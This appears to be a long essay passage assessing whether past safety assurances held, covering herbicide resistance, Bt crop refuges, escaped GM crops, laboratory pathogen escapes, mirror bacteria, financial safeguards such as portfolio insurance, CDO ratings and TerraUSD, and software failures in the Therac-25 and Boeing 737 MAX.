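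By September 2025, 62 weed species in 31 countries had evolved resistance to glyphosate. *Genetically modified (GM) crop use 1996–2024* gives the same total for June 2026 and adds that engineered crops did not cause all of the resistance. Australia has 21 resistant species and grows relatively few such crops. The assurance that resistance was unlikely failed, because 62 species are too many to count as exceptions. However, the first resistant weed took 22 years to appear, and relative to the area sprayed, resistance has evolved more slowly to glyphosate than to several other widely used types of weedkiller. A claim that glyphosate was less prone to resistance than those weedkillers would have been correct.

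There were warnings that weeds could become resistant to glyphosate. In March 1997 Green Left's *Weeds could develop resistance to Roundup* reported a review in which Jonathan Gressel, an expert on herbicide resistance, found fewer obstacles to this than people had supposed. The newspaper added that many experts were dismissing plans to manage resistance as unnecessary, which was the real harm done by the assurance. Researchers had also found resistant ryegrass in Australia in 1996, and Bradshaw and colleagues list a conference report from that year, "Glyphosate resistance in annual ryegrass", among their references. They may have thought the report unconfirmed, since they wrote only that there were no *verified* cases, but it should have made them less confident.

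### Refuges for insects

Scientists expected from the start that insects would become resistant to Bt crops, and they planned for it. These crops carry genes from *Bacillus thuringiensis*, a soil bacterium, and make proteins that kill certain caterpillars and beetles but are harmless to most other animals. *Global Patterns of Insect Resistance to Bt Crops* (Tabashnik, 2025) reports that models published in 1997 predicted pests could become resistant in as little as three years. The main defence is the refuge, an area of ordinary plants near the Bt crop where susceptible insects can survive.

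The reasoning is genetic. Suppose one copy in a thousand of some insect gene is the resistant version, and that an insect needs two such copies to survive on the crop. The share of insects with two copies is

0.001 × 0.001 = 1 in a million

and the share with exactly one is

2 × 0.001 × 0.999 ≈ 1 in 500

If an area supports a million moths and 5 percent of it is planted as a refuge, about one moth will survive on the Bt crop, while some 50,000 will emerge from the refuge, nearly all susceptible. The survivor will almost certainly mate with one of these, and their offspring will each have only one copy of the resistance gene and die on the crop. Without the refuge, any survivors could mate only with each other, and all their offspring would be resistant.

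The refuge strategy works well only if the plant makes enough toxin to kill insects with one copy of the resistance gene. If it doesn't, about 1,900 moths survive on the Bt crop instead of one, and the refuge has to be much larger to dilute them.

Bruce Tabashnik, an entomologist at the University of Arizona, and his colleagues examined 73 cases in *Global Patterns of Insect Resistance to Transgenic Bt Crops* (2023), each the response of one pest in one country to one Bt toxin. In 26 of them (36 percent), the pest had developed practical resistance, meaning resistance that makes the crop noticeably less effective. There had been 3 such cases in 2005. In 30 (41 percent), the pest was as susceptible as ever. The other 17 were early warnings, in which the pest had become less susceptible but nobody had yet reported a failing crop. By August 2024 the researchers had 80 cases, 30 of them with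 practical resistance. Their count includes successes as well as failures, but only for pests that somebody was monitoring.

The most useful comparisons involve cotton pests, and Tabashnik sets them out by country.

| Pest and country | Refuges | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Pink bollworm, United States | in use for the first ten years | no resistance, then eradication |
| Pink bollworm, China | scarce, later more abundant | resistance rose, then fell |
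| Pink bollworm, India | scarce | resistant to two toxins within ten years |
| Two *Helicoverpa* species, Australia | 70 percent at first | still susceptible |
| *Helicoverpa zea*, United States | as little as 4 percent | resistant to the first toxin by 2002 |

The *Helicoverpa* species differ between the two countries, so the refuges may not explain the whole contrast. The pink bollworm is better evidence because it is the same species everywhere. In the United States, though, refuges were not the only measure used against it. From 2006 to 2014, Arizona also released 11.4 billion sterile moths so that the few remaining wild ones would mostly mate without producing young. In China, farmers created the extra refuges almost by accident when they planted cheaper second-generation hybrid seed, about a quarter of which lacked the Bt gene.

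A safety measure that works only when people follow it has to be judged by what they actually do. The refuge strategy has done very well as a theory, but the assurance that it would keep Bt crops working held only partly, because it depended on millions of farmers giving up part of their fields to pests, and many didn't.

### Crops that got out

Companies have also undertaken to keep particular crops inside set limits, and three American cases show how that can fail.

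In 1998 US regulators approved StarLink, a Bt maize from Aventis, for animal feed only, because they could not rule out that its toxin might cause allergies in people. Aventis was supposed to ensure growers kept the grain out of food. In September 2000 campaigners had taco shells tested and found StarLink in them. StarLink grew on less than 1 percent of the country's maize land, but grain from many farms mixes in the same silos and mills, and food companies had to recall about 300 products. In 2003 farmers whose own maize had lost value won a settlement of about $110 million. Government scientists tested the blood of people who reported allergic reactions and found no sign that StarLink had caused them.

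In 2003 Scotts and Monsanto were growing glyphosate-resistant creeping bentgrass, a golf-course grass, on about 160 hectares in Oregon, inside a much larger control zone. Researchers from the US Environmental Protection Agency placed test plants in the surrounding area and found that wind-borne pollen from the engineered grass had pollinated some of them 21 kilometres away. Nothing in earlier trials on small plots had indicated that the pollen could travel that far. Resistant bentgrass was later found growing wild in eastern Oregon and Idaho, where it clogs irrigation ditches.

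LibertyLink rice 601 had never been approved for sale. Its field trials ended in 2001, but in August 2006 Bayer, which owned the variety, and the US government disclosed that traces of it were in the commercial rice supply. Japan and the European Union restricted imports, prices fell sharply, and in 2011 Bayer agreed to pay farmers up to $750 million. Government investigators never determined how the rice had entered the supply.

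Containment failed each time, yet nobody has shown that any of the three harmed anyone's health. Whether an assurance held therefore depends on the hazard it covered. The assurance that StarLink would stay out of the food supply failed, but the assurance that it would not make people ill held, as far as anyone can tell. These cases are also famous because they went wrong, and three escapes would be a tiny share of the more than 10,000 applications for field trials that the US Department of Agriculture had approved by 2005. But the department's auditors found that year that it often did not know where the trials were or what had become of the plants afterwards, so a low count of known escapes is weak evidence that escapes were rare.

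### Laboratory escapes

The same difficulty affects laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues (2023) searched journals, databases and news reports for *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021*. They found 309 people who had caught an infection in a laboratory, eight of whom died, and 16 accidental escapes of pathogens.

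Most of these accidents were mundane. A common form of *Salmonella* caused half of the infections, and 109 of those came from one outbreak in American teaching and hospital laboratories. Mistakes in procedure caused 69 percent of all infections. Nine people pricked themselves with needles carrying engineered vaccinia, a relative of smallpox that researchers use to deliver genes, and all survived. So recombinant organisms have infected laboratory workers, though the barriers of 1976 dealt mainly with *E. coli*.

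The escapes varied far more in how many people they infected, and several infected nobody. In 2004 SARS escaped from a virology institute in Beijing and led to 11 cases. In 2019 a vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China, used expired disinfectant, and 10,528 people caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease that can cause fever and joint pain for months. That one escape infected 34 times as many people as all the laboratory infections in the review combined. An average taken over a quiet period would not have shown that an escape could be this large.

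The review cannot give an infection rate, because nobody knows how many people worked with these microbes or for how long. The 309 infections come to about 14 a year. If 100,000 people worldwide were at risk, that would be 1.4 per 10,000 each year, and if a million were, it would be 0.14 per 10,000. The count is also uncertain, because laboratories mostly report accidents voluntarily, and Blacksell and colleagues warn that their total may be "the tip of the iceberg". *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections*, a newer review by much the same group (Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues), covers only about three more years but counts 712 infections. Laboratories can't have become that much more dangerous in three years, so most of the increase presumably comes from searching differently.

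One of the 16 incidents does test a public assurance. From the mid-1980s, health authorities said that only two laboratories, one American and one Soviet, still held smallpox virus. In July 2014, staff clearing a cold-storage room on the NIH campus in Maryland found forgotten vials of it from the 1950s, so the assurance had been wrong for some thirty years. Nobody caught smallpox from the vials, but this was due more to luck than to control.

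### A warning from the builders

In December 2024 a group of scientists advised against building mirror bacteria, which some of them had hoped to build. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, called left-handed and right-handed. All known life makes its proteins from left-handed parts and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. None exists yet, and Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, estimates that the first is ten to thirty years away.

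*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) argues that immune systems might barely respond to a mirror bacterium, one built from molecules of the opposite handedness, because they recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules. Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it, and many predators of bacteria might not eat it. It might still find enough food, because some nutrients have no handedness and common bacteria such as *E. coli* can live on those alone. Adamala and colleagues cannot rule out lethal infections across a large share of plant and animal species, including humans.

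They also considered containment and rejected it. The bacterium could be made to depend on a chemical found only in a laboratory, much like the weakened strain of 1976. They objected that it might evolve to survive without the chemical, that people make mistakes even in the most secure laboratories, and that once a safe version existed, someone else could fairly easily remove the safeguard. The last argument is the strongest, because it would apply even if the barrier worked perfectly. They saw little benefit to justify the risk, since chemists can make useful mirror molecules without mirror life. They therefore recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria, even with built-in containment, and that funders refuse to support attempts.

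This warning is more credible than most because some of its authors had themselves held creating mirror bacteria as a long-term goal. They report that most of the group began as sceptics. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) quotes John Glass, a synthetic biologist, as saying that "pretty much everyone agrees" it is a very bad idea, but Glass is one of the warning's 38 authors and so not an independent judge of the consensus.

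Still, Berg and his colleagues were also experts warning about their own work, and what they feared from K-12 did not happen. They could test those fears by putting a tumour virus into bacteria and feeding the bacteria to mice. The equivalent experiment for mirror life would require building the organism, so if everyone follows the advice not to build it, nobody will learn whether the advice was needed. Researchers can test parts of the argument safely, for instance by exposing immune cells to mirror proteins. Experiments so far suggest that such proteins do not reliably trigger antibodies, as Adamala and colleagues would expect. They want more such experiments and say they would reconsider if these produced compelling evidence that mirror life is safe.

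## Financial engineering: portfolio insurance, rated securities and risk models

Several financial safeguards worked while few people used them and failed after many did. Prices depend on what investors do, so trust in a safeguard can affect whether it works, whereas a microbe behaves the same way whether or not anyone trusts the laboratory that holds it. Investors who think they are protected take bigger risks, and they may all plan to sell at the same time.

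### Portfolio insurance

A pension fund that owns shares would like to gain when the market rises without losing more than a set amount when it falls. In the late 1970s Hayne Leland and Mark Rubinstein, finance professors at Berkeley, worked out a way to do this without buying insurance. The fund sells shares as prices fall and buys them back as prices rise, in amounts calculated with a formula from options theory.

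In a simplified version of portfolio insurance, a fund has $100 million and must not drop below $90 million. It holds shares worth five times the gap between its value and that floor, so it starts with $50 million in shares and $50 million in cash. If shares fall by 10 percent, the fund is worth $95 million and the gap has halved, so it can now hold only $25 million in shares. It still has $45 million in shares, so it sells $20 million of them. If it can keep selling in small steps, it never reaches the floor.

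Rubinstein wrote in 1985 that an insured portfolio was equivalent to the same portfolio plus a policy guaranteeing it against loss until a stated date. This assurance was unusually complete, since it specified the hazard, the means of protection and the period covered. It depended on someone always being willing to buy at close to the last price. Bruce Jacobs, of the insurer Prudential, had warned in a 1983 memo that if many investors used portfolio insurance, price movements would snowball.

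By October 1987 investors had insured $60 to $90 billion of shares this way, according to the Brady report (Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms, 1988). The amount had more than quadrupled that year. Most insurers sold index futures, contracts whose value follows a share index, because this was quicker and cheaper than selling hundreds of different shares.

The market fell about 10 percent between Wednesday 14 October and Friday 16 October. Under their formulas, the insurers should have sold at least $12 billion by then, but they had sold less than $4 billion. Other traders could work out that more sales were coming and sold first. On Monday the insurers sold about $4 billion of futures and $2 billion of shares. Futures became much cheaper than the shares they represented, so arbitrageurs, who profit from such gaps, bought futures and sold shares, which spread the fall from the futures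 market in Chicago to the stock market in New York. Engineers would call these markets tightly coupled, because trouble in one reached the other before anyone could intervene.

The Dow Jones index lost 22.6 percent that day. If the fund in the example had been unable to sell during the fall, it would have ended with

50 × (1 − 0.226) + 50 = $88.7 million

which is below its floor. Real insurers did sell, but only a small fraction of what their formulas demanded. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms estimated that the models called for $20 to $30 billion of sales over the few days of the crash. The specialists, the New York dealers responsible for keeping trading orderly, had at most $3 billion to buy with on Monday morning. Each fund had planned as though it would be selling more or less alone, which the Brady report called an "illusion of liquidity".

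Portfolio insurance had also made the funds' position riskier beforehand. Pension managers who adopted it typically bought more shares because they thought they could sell quickly, and their buying helped push prices up in 1987.

How far portfolio insurance caused the crash is disputed. *Stock Market Crashes* (1993) calls the explanation above the "Cascade Theory" and describes it as perhaps the most widely held view.

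The objections to blaming portfolio insurance are serious. Portfolio insurers accounted for only about $6 billion, or 15 percent, of the $41 billion of shares and futures traded on the Monday of the crash, and foreign markets with little or no portfolio insurance also fell steeply. Federal Reserve History's *Stock Market Crash of 1987* makes the more modest claim that the insurance "accelerated the crash's pace", which seems right.

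Rubinstein's guarantee counts as a failure however this question is settled, because the sales it required could not all take place in the kind of market fall it was meant to protect against. Some funds that sold early may still have stayed above their floors.

### Manufacturing a top rating

The next safeguard was meant to turn risky loans into safe investments. In a collateralised debt obligation (CDO), the owner of a pool of loans or bonds sells claims on it, called tranches, which are ranked by priority of payment. The junior tranche absorbs the first losses, and the senior tranche loses money only after the others have nothing left.

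Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2008), in *The Economics of Structured Finance*, explain this with two bonds, each of which pays $1 or, with a probability of 10 percent, nothing. The junior tranche pays $1 only if both bonds pay. The senior tranche pays $1 unless both default, and the chance of that depends on how strongly the defaults are correlated:

P(both default) = 0.1² + correlation × 0.1 × 0.9

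| Correlation | Senior tranche fails | Junior tranche fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 19% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 17.2% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 14.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

The two columns always add up to 20 percent. Tranching moves risk between investors without removing any. If the bonds always default together, the senior tranche is no safer than a single bond.

Banks also pooled the middle tranches of many CDOs and divided them again. Coval and colleagues simulated this with 40 pools of 100 bonds, each bond with a 5 percent chance of default over five years. In the original pools, the senior tranche made up 88 percent of the value and was rated AAA, the highest rating. They then built a second-layer CDO from the middle tranches, and its middle tranche was also rated AAA. When they raised the bonds' chance of default to 10 percent, the first-layer senior tranche lost about 0.01 percent of its expected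 payout, while the second-layer AAA tranche lost half. Many CDOs of the 2000s were second-layer products because they consisted of tranches of subprime mortgage pools. Subprime mortgages are loans to people with poor credit.

A credit rating is close to a numerical assurance. The agencies stress that ratings only rank securities from safer to riskier, but their models used specific default rates. Fitch's ranged from 0.02 percent a year for AAA bonds, or about 0.1 percent over five years, to 0.75 percent a year for the weakest investment-grade bonds.

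What happened to CDOs was far worse. Larry Cordell, Yilin Huang and Meredith Williams of the Philadelphia Federal Reserve identified 727 CDOs built from asset-backed securities, worth $641 billion when issued between 1999 and 2007. They estimated the eventual write-downs at $420 billion, or about 65 percent of the amount issued. Lower-rated tranches cannot account for all of that. Coval and colleagues cite a Fitch estimate that roughly 60 percent of structured products were rated AAA. If the same share applied to these CDOs, about $385 billion was AAA and $256 billion was not. Even if the lower-rated tranches lost everything, the other $164 billion of losses fell on AAA tranches, a loss rate of

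164 / 385 ≈ 43%

Write-downs and defaults are different measures, but no choice of measure closes a gap that wide.

First-layer mortgage securities did much better. Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig tracked privately issued American ones to the end of 2013 and found that those rated AAA had lost 2.3 percent on average, with subprime AAA securities doing particularly well. The AAA assurance therefore partly held for mortgage securities but failed for CDOs built from them, roughly as one would expect from the simulation.

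The rating agencies had little relevant evidence, because large-scale subprime lending was recent and defaults had been low while house prices rose. In March 2007 the investment firm First Pacific Advisors discovered that a Fitch model assumed house prices would keep rising. The agencies also had a large financial stake, since Moody's earned 44 percent of its 2006 revenue from rating structured products.

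Investors' trust in the ratings then changed mortgage lending. Their demand for AAA securities made borrowing cheaper and helped inflate house prices. Subprime lending grew from $97 billion in 1996 to about $600 billion in 2006, while borrowers' credit quality declined and more of them got loans with little or no proof of income. The agencies were using the record of older, more careful lending to judge loans that existed partly because of the agencies' own ratings.

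### Greenspan, the IMF and Bernanke

In *Risk Transfer and Financial Stability* (2005), Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the US Federal Reserve, gave a qualified assurance about derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on some other asset. He said that derivatives and the risk management that came with them were key factors behind the "greater resilience" of the largest financial institutions. He cited those institutions' good performance in the credit downturn of 2001–02 and a regulators' study that had found no "hidden concentrations" of credit risk.

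He added substantial caveats. He said that passing on a risk works only if the party taking it can pay, and that some of the newer products had not been through a period of stress. He relayed the regulators' advice that CDO investors should check the assumed correlations and not rely solely on ratings. But he argued that private firms watching one another had generally restrained excessive risk-taking far better than government regulation.

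The assurance failed. In September 2008 Lehman Brothers went bankrupt, and the government rescued the insurer AIG, which had sold protection on nearly $80 billion of CDOs. Greenspan's warnings about counterparties and correlations proved correct and should appear in the entry beside the score. He seems to have believed his claims about private discipline, since he told Congress in October 2008 he was in a state of "shocked disbelief".

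In the International Monetary Fund's *Summing Up by the Chairman* (2006), part of that April's financial stability report, the Fund's directors agreed that spreading credit risk had made the financial system "more resilient and stable". They thought the coming turn in the credit cycle might expose weak spots but was "unlikely to pose systemic risks". At the press conference, the Fund said the near-term outlook for stability was "as good as it gets", according to its *Transcript of a Press Conference on the Global Financial Stability Report* (2006).

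The directors also noted that no severe downturn had tested the new markets and that data on who now held the risks were scarce. They named subprime mortgages as the main area of concern in housing finance. The statement about systemic risk still proved wrong. Markets were in turmoil within about eighteen months of the report, and by spring 2008 the Fund estimated potential losses at $945 billion.

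Some of the IMF's own staff had seen the mechanism coming. *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011), by the Fund's Independent Evaluation Office, records that the spring 2005 stability report warned that firms' risk models were too similar and could cause a rush for the exit. The autumn report added that many investors were following similar strategies and relying on untested correlation assumptions. Raghuram Rajan, then the Fund's chief economist, gave a related warning to a gathering of central bankers that August. But the evaluation concludes that the stability reports described the risks in general terms, without estimating their scale, and undercut the warnings with an optimistic overall message. It lists groupthink among the causes.

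Ben Bernanke, Greenspan's successor, gave the most quoted of the three assurances on 28 March 2007. He told Congress that "at this juncture" the effect of the subprime problems on the wider economy and financial markets "seems likely to be contained" (Bernanke 2007, *The economic outlook*). He added that the housing correction could prove more severe than expected and that subprime trouble might make it worse. He had reasons for optimism, since variable-rate subprime loans were a bit under 10 percent of all mortgages and borrowers with good credit were still paying on time.

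Bernanke's assurance that the subprime problem would likely be contained also proved wrong. At a later hearing of the Joint Economic Committee, Senator Charles Schumer told him that the subprime mess had "not been contained". Bernanke had only called containment likely, so this one miss does not show that he was badly calibrated. But his reasoning had a flaw, because he compared subprime loans with the whole mortgage market. The danger depended on who had borrowed heavily to hold securities based on those loans, and nobody had good figures for that.

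Central bankers' reassurances are also hard to interpret because a public warning can cause the harm it describes. If the head of the Federal Reserve says that banks may fail, depositors and lenders may withdraw their money and cause the failures. A privately worried official therefore has a legitimate reason to sound calm, so listeners can infer less from that calm than from a chemist's or an engineer's. Nothing in Bernanke's testimony indicates that he was hiding greater concern.

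### Value at risk

Most assurances about finance have no number to check. Banks' daily risk forecasts are an exception. Value at risk is the loss that a bank expects its trading portfolio to exceed only on a stated share of days. If the one-day figure at 99 percent confidence is $50 million, the bank expects to lose more than that on one trading day in a hundred. Over a year of 250 trading days, an accurate model should produce

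250 × 0.01 = 2.5

such days, which bankers call exceptions. Under rules that took effect in the late 1990s, regulators let large banks use their own models to set capital for trading losses and raised the requirement for banks with five or more exceptions in a year.

Jeremy Berkowitz and James O'Brien obtained the daily loss forecasts and trading results of six large American banks from January 1998 to March 2000. They found that the forecasts were mostly too cautious, with losses exceeding them on fewer than one day in a hundred. One reason is that the trading results included fees and other steady income, which the models left out. The penalty for losses beyond the forecast also gave banks a reason to set their forecasts high. But losses sometimes exceeded the forecast by a lot, and the days when they exceeded it clustered in the late summer and autumn of 1998, after Russia defaulted on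 its debt.

Excess caution is an error of calibration as well. A bank with an accurate model would get through 500 days without a single exception less than 1 percent of the time:

0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7%

Such a clean record mainly showed that the stated limit was too high for ordinary days, but an outsider could easily mistake it for proof of very good control.

O'Brien and Paweł Szerszeń later repeated the exercise for several large banks with data that ran into the 2008 crisis. Before the crisis, the forecasts were again very conservative. During it, exceptions were far too frequent and came in clusters, because the models adjusted too slowly to the new conditions. Simple statistical forecasts, which used only each bank's past trading results and gave more weight to recent swings, were more accurate in both periods. The banks could therefore have made better forecasts with the data they had, even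 during the crisis.

Losses exceeded the value-at-risk figure no more often than predicted before the crisis, but more often during it. People often read the figure as a worst case, although it does not measure how large the loss would be on the remaining 1 percent of days. Value at risk can also add to the danger when many banks use it, because rising volatility pushes up every bank's figure at about the same time, and banks that hit their risk limits have to sell, much as the portfolio insurers did.

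### Lehman's interest rate swaps

One safeguard, the clearing house for interest rate swaps, worked in the worst month of the crisis. In an interest rate swap, two parties exchange interest payments for years, usually a fixed rate for a variable one. If one party fails, the other may have to replace the contract at a worse price. A clearing house reduces this risk by standing between the two parties and guaranteeing both sides. Each member deposits margin, which should cover the cost of closing out its contracts, and all members pay into a default fund in case the margin runs out.

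When Lehman failed on 15 September 2008, the London clearing house LCH.Clearnet was guaranteeing over 66,000 of Lehman's swaps, with a face value of $9 trillion. The amount at risk was far smaller, because face value is only used to calculate the interest payments. Traders seconded from member banks helped LCH hedge the portfolio against changes in interest rates, and LCH then auctioned it to the other members, currency by currency. LCH finished in about three weeks and used roughly a third of Lehman's margin and none of the default fund.

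The assurance implied by LCH's rules, that the other members would get what their contracts promised, held up in a real test. The contracts were standard and easy to price, the members had rehearsed a default, and they had reason to bid sensibly because they would have shared any remaining loss. Adding users does not weaken this safeguard as quickly as it weakens portfolio insurance, because each new member brings its own deposit.

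But clearing houses have failed. In the crash of October 1987, the body that guaranteed Hong Kong's futures contracts needed a HK$2 billion rescue. In 2018 one Norwegian power trader defaulted, which cost other members of Nasdaq's European clearing house about €107 million. In 2008 LCH had to handle the default of only one large member, Lehman, while governments were keeping most of the others afloat. Regulators have since pushed far more swaps into clearing, and several big members failing together would be a harder test than Lehman was.

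### TerraUSD

Terraform Labs, a company run by Do Kwon, launched the digital currency TerraUSD in 2020 and promised that one unit would stay worth one dollar. Most such "stablecoins" rely on reserves of cash or government debt, but TerraUSD relied mainly on a second currency, Luna. Anyone could exchange one TerraUSD for a dollar's worth of newly created Luna, so if TerraUSD slipped to 98 cents, traders could buy it, swap it and make two cents. Their buying was supposed to push the price back up.

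The weakness of this mechanism is that it has to create more Luna as Luna's price falls. Redeeming $1 billion of TerraUSD creates 12.5 million Luna at $80 each, a billion at $1, and 100 billion at one cent. The added supply pushes the price down further, so the next redemption has to create even more. The mechanism could absorb redemptions by a few nervous holders, but Luna was valuable largely because people expected TerraUSD to succeed, and it lost its value when they stopped expecting that.

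In May 2022 large withdrawals pushed TerraUSD below a dollar, and holders rushed to redeem. Within about a week the supply of Luna rose from around 350 million to 6.5 trillion, and the two currencies together lost more than $40 billion in value. Terraform's allies had built up a bitcoin reserve as a second defence, but spending most of it made no lasting difference. The assurance failed after clear warnings. A similar currency, Iron, had collapsed in June 2021, and later that year the law professor Ryan Clements published *Built to Fail*, a paper on such coins.

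Kwon's assurance was also dishonest. When TerraUSD fell to about 92 cents in May 2021, a trading firm bought large amounts to support the price. TerraUSD recovered, and Terraform publicly credited its algorithm. Over the next year, TerraUSD in circulation grew from about $2 billion to $18 billion. Kwon pleaded guilty to fraud in 2025 and admitted that he had concealed the firm's role.

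## Software: medical machines, aircraft, accounting systems and leaked exploits

A programming error is present from the day the software is delivered, but it may do no harm for years, until someone happens to enter a particular sequence of commands. A long record without accidents may therefore mean only that nobody has entered that sequence yet. Valves and pumps, by contrast, wear out at rates engineers can estimate from older ones.

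### The Therac-25

The state-owned company Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) put the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, on the market in late 1982. It treated patients with either electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired an electron beam at a target, using a beam about 100 times stronger than the one for electron treatment. A filter then weakened the X-rays and evened them out. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path for each treatment. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient could get a huge overdose.

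AECL's previous machine, the Therac-20, had separate circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that AECL left many of them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software that a single programmer had written over several years.

In March 1983 AECL analysed the machine's hazards with a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the failures that could cause it. The analysts put the probability of "computer selects wrong mode" at 4 in a billion and of "computer selects wrong energy" at 1 in 100 billion, without justifying either figure. They left out programming errors, reasoning that extensive testing had already reduced them, so the figures seem to have covered only hardware faults in the computer.

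Between June 1985 and January 1987, six patients received massive overdoses from the eleven machines in use. Two were men treated in Tyler, Texas, three weeks apart in the spring of 1986. Both times the operator typed "x" for X-ray out of habit and quickly corrected it to "e" for electrons. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the program checked for corrections only at the start of that period. She finished the correction within those eight seconds, so the turntable moved to the electron position while the beam stayed at its X-ray settings.

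The first time, the machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain, and a dose far below the one prescribed. The operator pressed the key to proceed, as she had after many harmless stoppages. The patient, who was due 180 rads, had probably received between 16,500 and 25,000. He died five months later, and the second man died within three weeks of his treatment.

A rough calculation shows how far off the fault tree was. The Tyler clinic had treated more than 500 patients in two years. Suppose that each came 20 times, that all eleven machines were equally busy, and that AECL's 4 in a billion was the chance per treatment:

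11 × 500 × 20 = 110,000 treatments

110,000 × 4 / 1,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0004 expected errors

Tyler alone had two.

The fault tree was an internal document, so the assurance to score is one AECL gave its customers in September 1985. A patient in Hamilton, Ontario, had suffered a serious radiation injury that July. AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault, but they suspected a switch that detected the turntable's position, so they redesigned that part of the system. AECL then told hospitals that the change had made the machine safer by "at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000, but told the US regulator that it could not be sure what had caused the accident.

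The assurance failed within three months, when a modified machine in Yakima, Washington, overdosed a woman. It also made the failure harder to recognise, because the hospital's staff, as its physicist later wrote, had not believed the machine could be at fault after such an improvement. When they asked AECL anyway, it replied that no malfunction or operator error could have caused the injury and that there had apparently been no similar cases. AECL staff told the Tyler clinic much the same in March 1986. The clinic put its machine back into service on 7 April, and the second man received his overdose on 11 April.

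AECL's engineers may well have believed that an overdose was impossible, because they had tried to produce one and failed. The claim that there had been no other cases is much harder to excuse, because the company had itself investigated the Hamilton accident, and another patient, in Georgia, had sued it in November.

Fritz Hager, the Tyler clinic's physicist, found the fault by repeating the operator's steps with her until the malfunction came back. It appeared only when they typed fast, which AECL's engineers had not been doing. In January 1987 a different programming error caused another overdose at Yakima, and AECL finally added hardware safeguards.

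The Therac-20 also contained the Tyler error. At the University of Chicago, students learning to use that machine made so many odd corrections that its fuses sometimes blew three times a week. Nobody was hurt, because the separate circuits kept the beam from coming on. This suggests that the hardware AECL had left out of the Therac-25 would have saved the Tyler patients. In *The Therac-25* (2017), Leveson found that many engineers were still overconfident in software, and that software often controlled even the hardware backups that machines did have.

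### Flight software before the 737 MAX

Airlines have trusted software with far more lives than AECL did, and until 2018 the trust looked well placed. US and European regulators require any failure that could bring down an airliner to be so unlikely that nobody expects it during the entire service of that type of aircraft. Engineers usually take this to mean less than once in a billion flight hours. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, gives one derivation. Suppose that 100 aircraft of a type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years:

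100 × 3,000 × 33 ≈ 10 million hours

If an aircraft has 10 systems, and each can cause a crash in 10 ways, there are 100 possible causes. Each cause has to occur less than once in a billion hours to keep the expected rate below one crash in 10 million hours.

No manufacturer can test a program for a billion hours. Regulators have instead accepted software whose developers followed a set of guidelines, known from 1992 as DO-178B. Developers had to meet 66 objectives for the most critical programs, including ones on written requirements, design reviews and tests, and 28 for programs whose failure would be only a minor problem.

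Rushby reports that, as of 2011, nobody had attributed a crash in passenger service to a software error. *The Efficacy of DO-178B* (Daniels, 2014) found the same and called it a "comforting and surprising result". Airliners fly tens of millions of hours a year, so software errors had ample opportunity to cause a crash, and the assurance held. Software has also prevented crashes. Half of all aviation deaths used to come from pilots flying sound aircraft into the ground, and warning systems that depend on software have largely ended such accidents.

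A less serious failure occurred in 2008, when a Qantas Airbus pitched sharply downwards twice over Western Australia, injuring more than 100 people. Its flight computers had mishandled false readings of the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air.

The record is also narrower than it sounds, because DO-178B is meant to ensure that a program does what its written requirements say. If the requirements are wrong, the program can pass every check and still be dangerous, and investigators may then blame the aircraft's design or the crew. Leveson and Turner thought the Therac-25 accidents unusual for involving coding errors, since most accidents involving computers have come from mistaken or incomplete requirements.

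No one fully knows why the approach works. Rushby points out that regulators demand lower failure rates for more critical software, but they ask developers for more evidence that the software is correct. There had been little study of why more evidence of correctness should lead to fewer failures. He suspects that much of the success is due to the industry investigating every accident, changing its designs slowly, and leaving the work to a few experienced companies. Daniels worried that the industry could drop an important practice because it doesn't know which ones matter.

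### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX entered airline service in 2017 with larger engines than earlier 737s. The engines tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack was already high, so Boeing added software called MCAS. When a sensor showed a high angle of attack, MCAS moved part of the tail to bring the nose down. It relied on one sensor at a time. If that sensor wrongly read high, MCAS would push the nose down in normal flight, and again five seconds after the pilots corrected it.

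Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate when it should not. It rated this hazard "major", two grades below "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond at once with a procedure they already knew. Such assumptions were standard, and guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, supported them. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US accident investigators, describes how Boeing tested them. Pilots in a simulator felt the nose drop and dealt with it. But Boeing had not simulated the sensor failure itself, so the test left out most of what would make the real event confusing, including the shaking of the captain's control column and the warnings about airspeed and altitude.

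Boeing also had a test result that contradicted its assumptions. FAA guidance gave pilots about four seconds to recognise and react to this kind of fault, but in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds in a simulator and described the outcome as catastrophic. Airline pilots did not know that MCAS existed. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, reports that Boeing recorded the simulator result in at least six internal documents, but that the staff found no sign Boeing had told the FAA.

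On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. A sensor had failed, and the flight-control software MCAS had pushed the nose down more than 20 times. About a month later Boeing said in a press release that the MAX was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies", and highlighted signs that the pilots and poor maintenance had contributed to the crash.

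The FAA's staff were less confident. In early December they estimated that without a change to MCAS, the fleet could have more than 15 fatal crashes over its life, killing over 2,900 people. The estimate already accounted for an emergency directive reminding pilots what to do. The FAA did not publish it, and let the aircraft keep flying because it expected Boeing to fix the software by July 2019.

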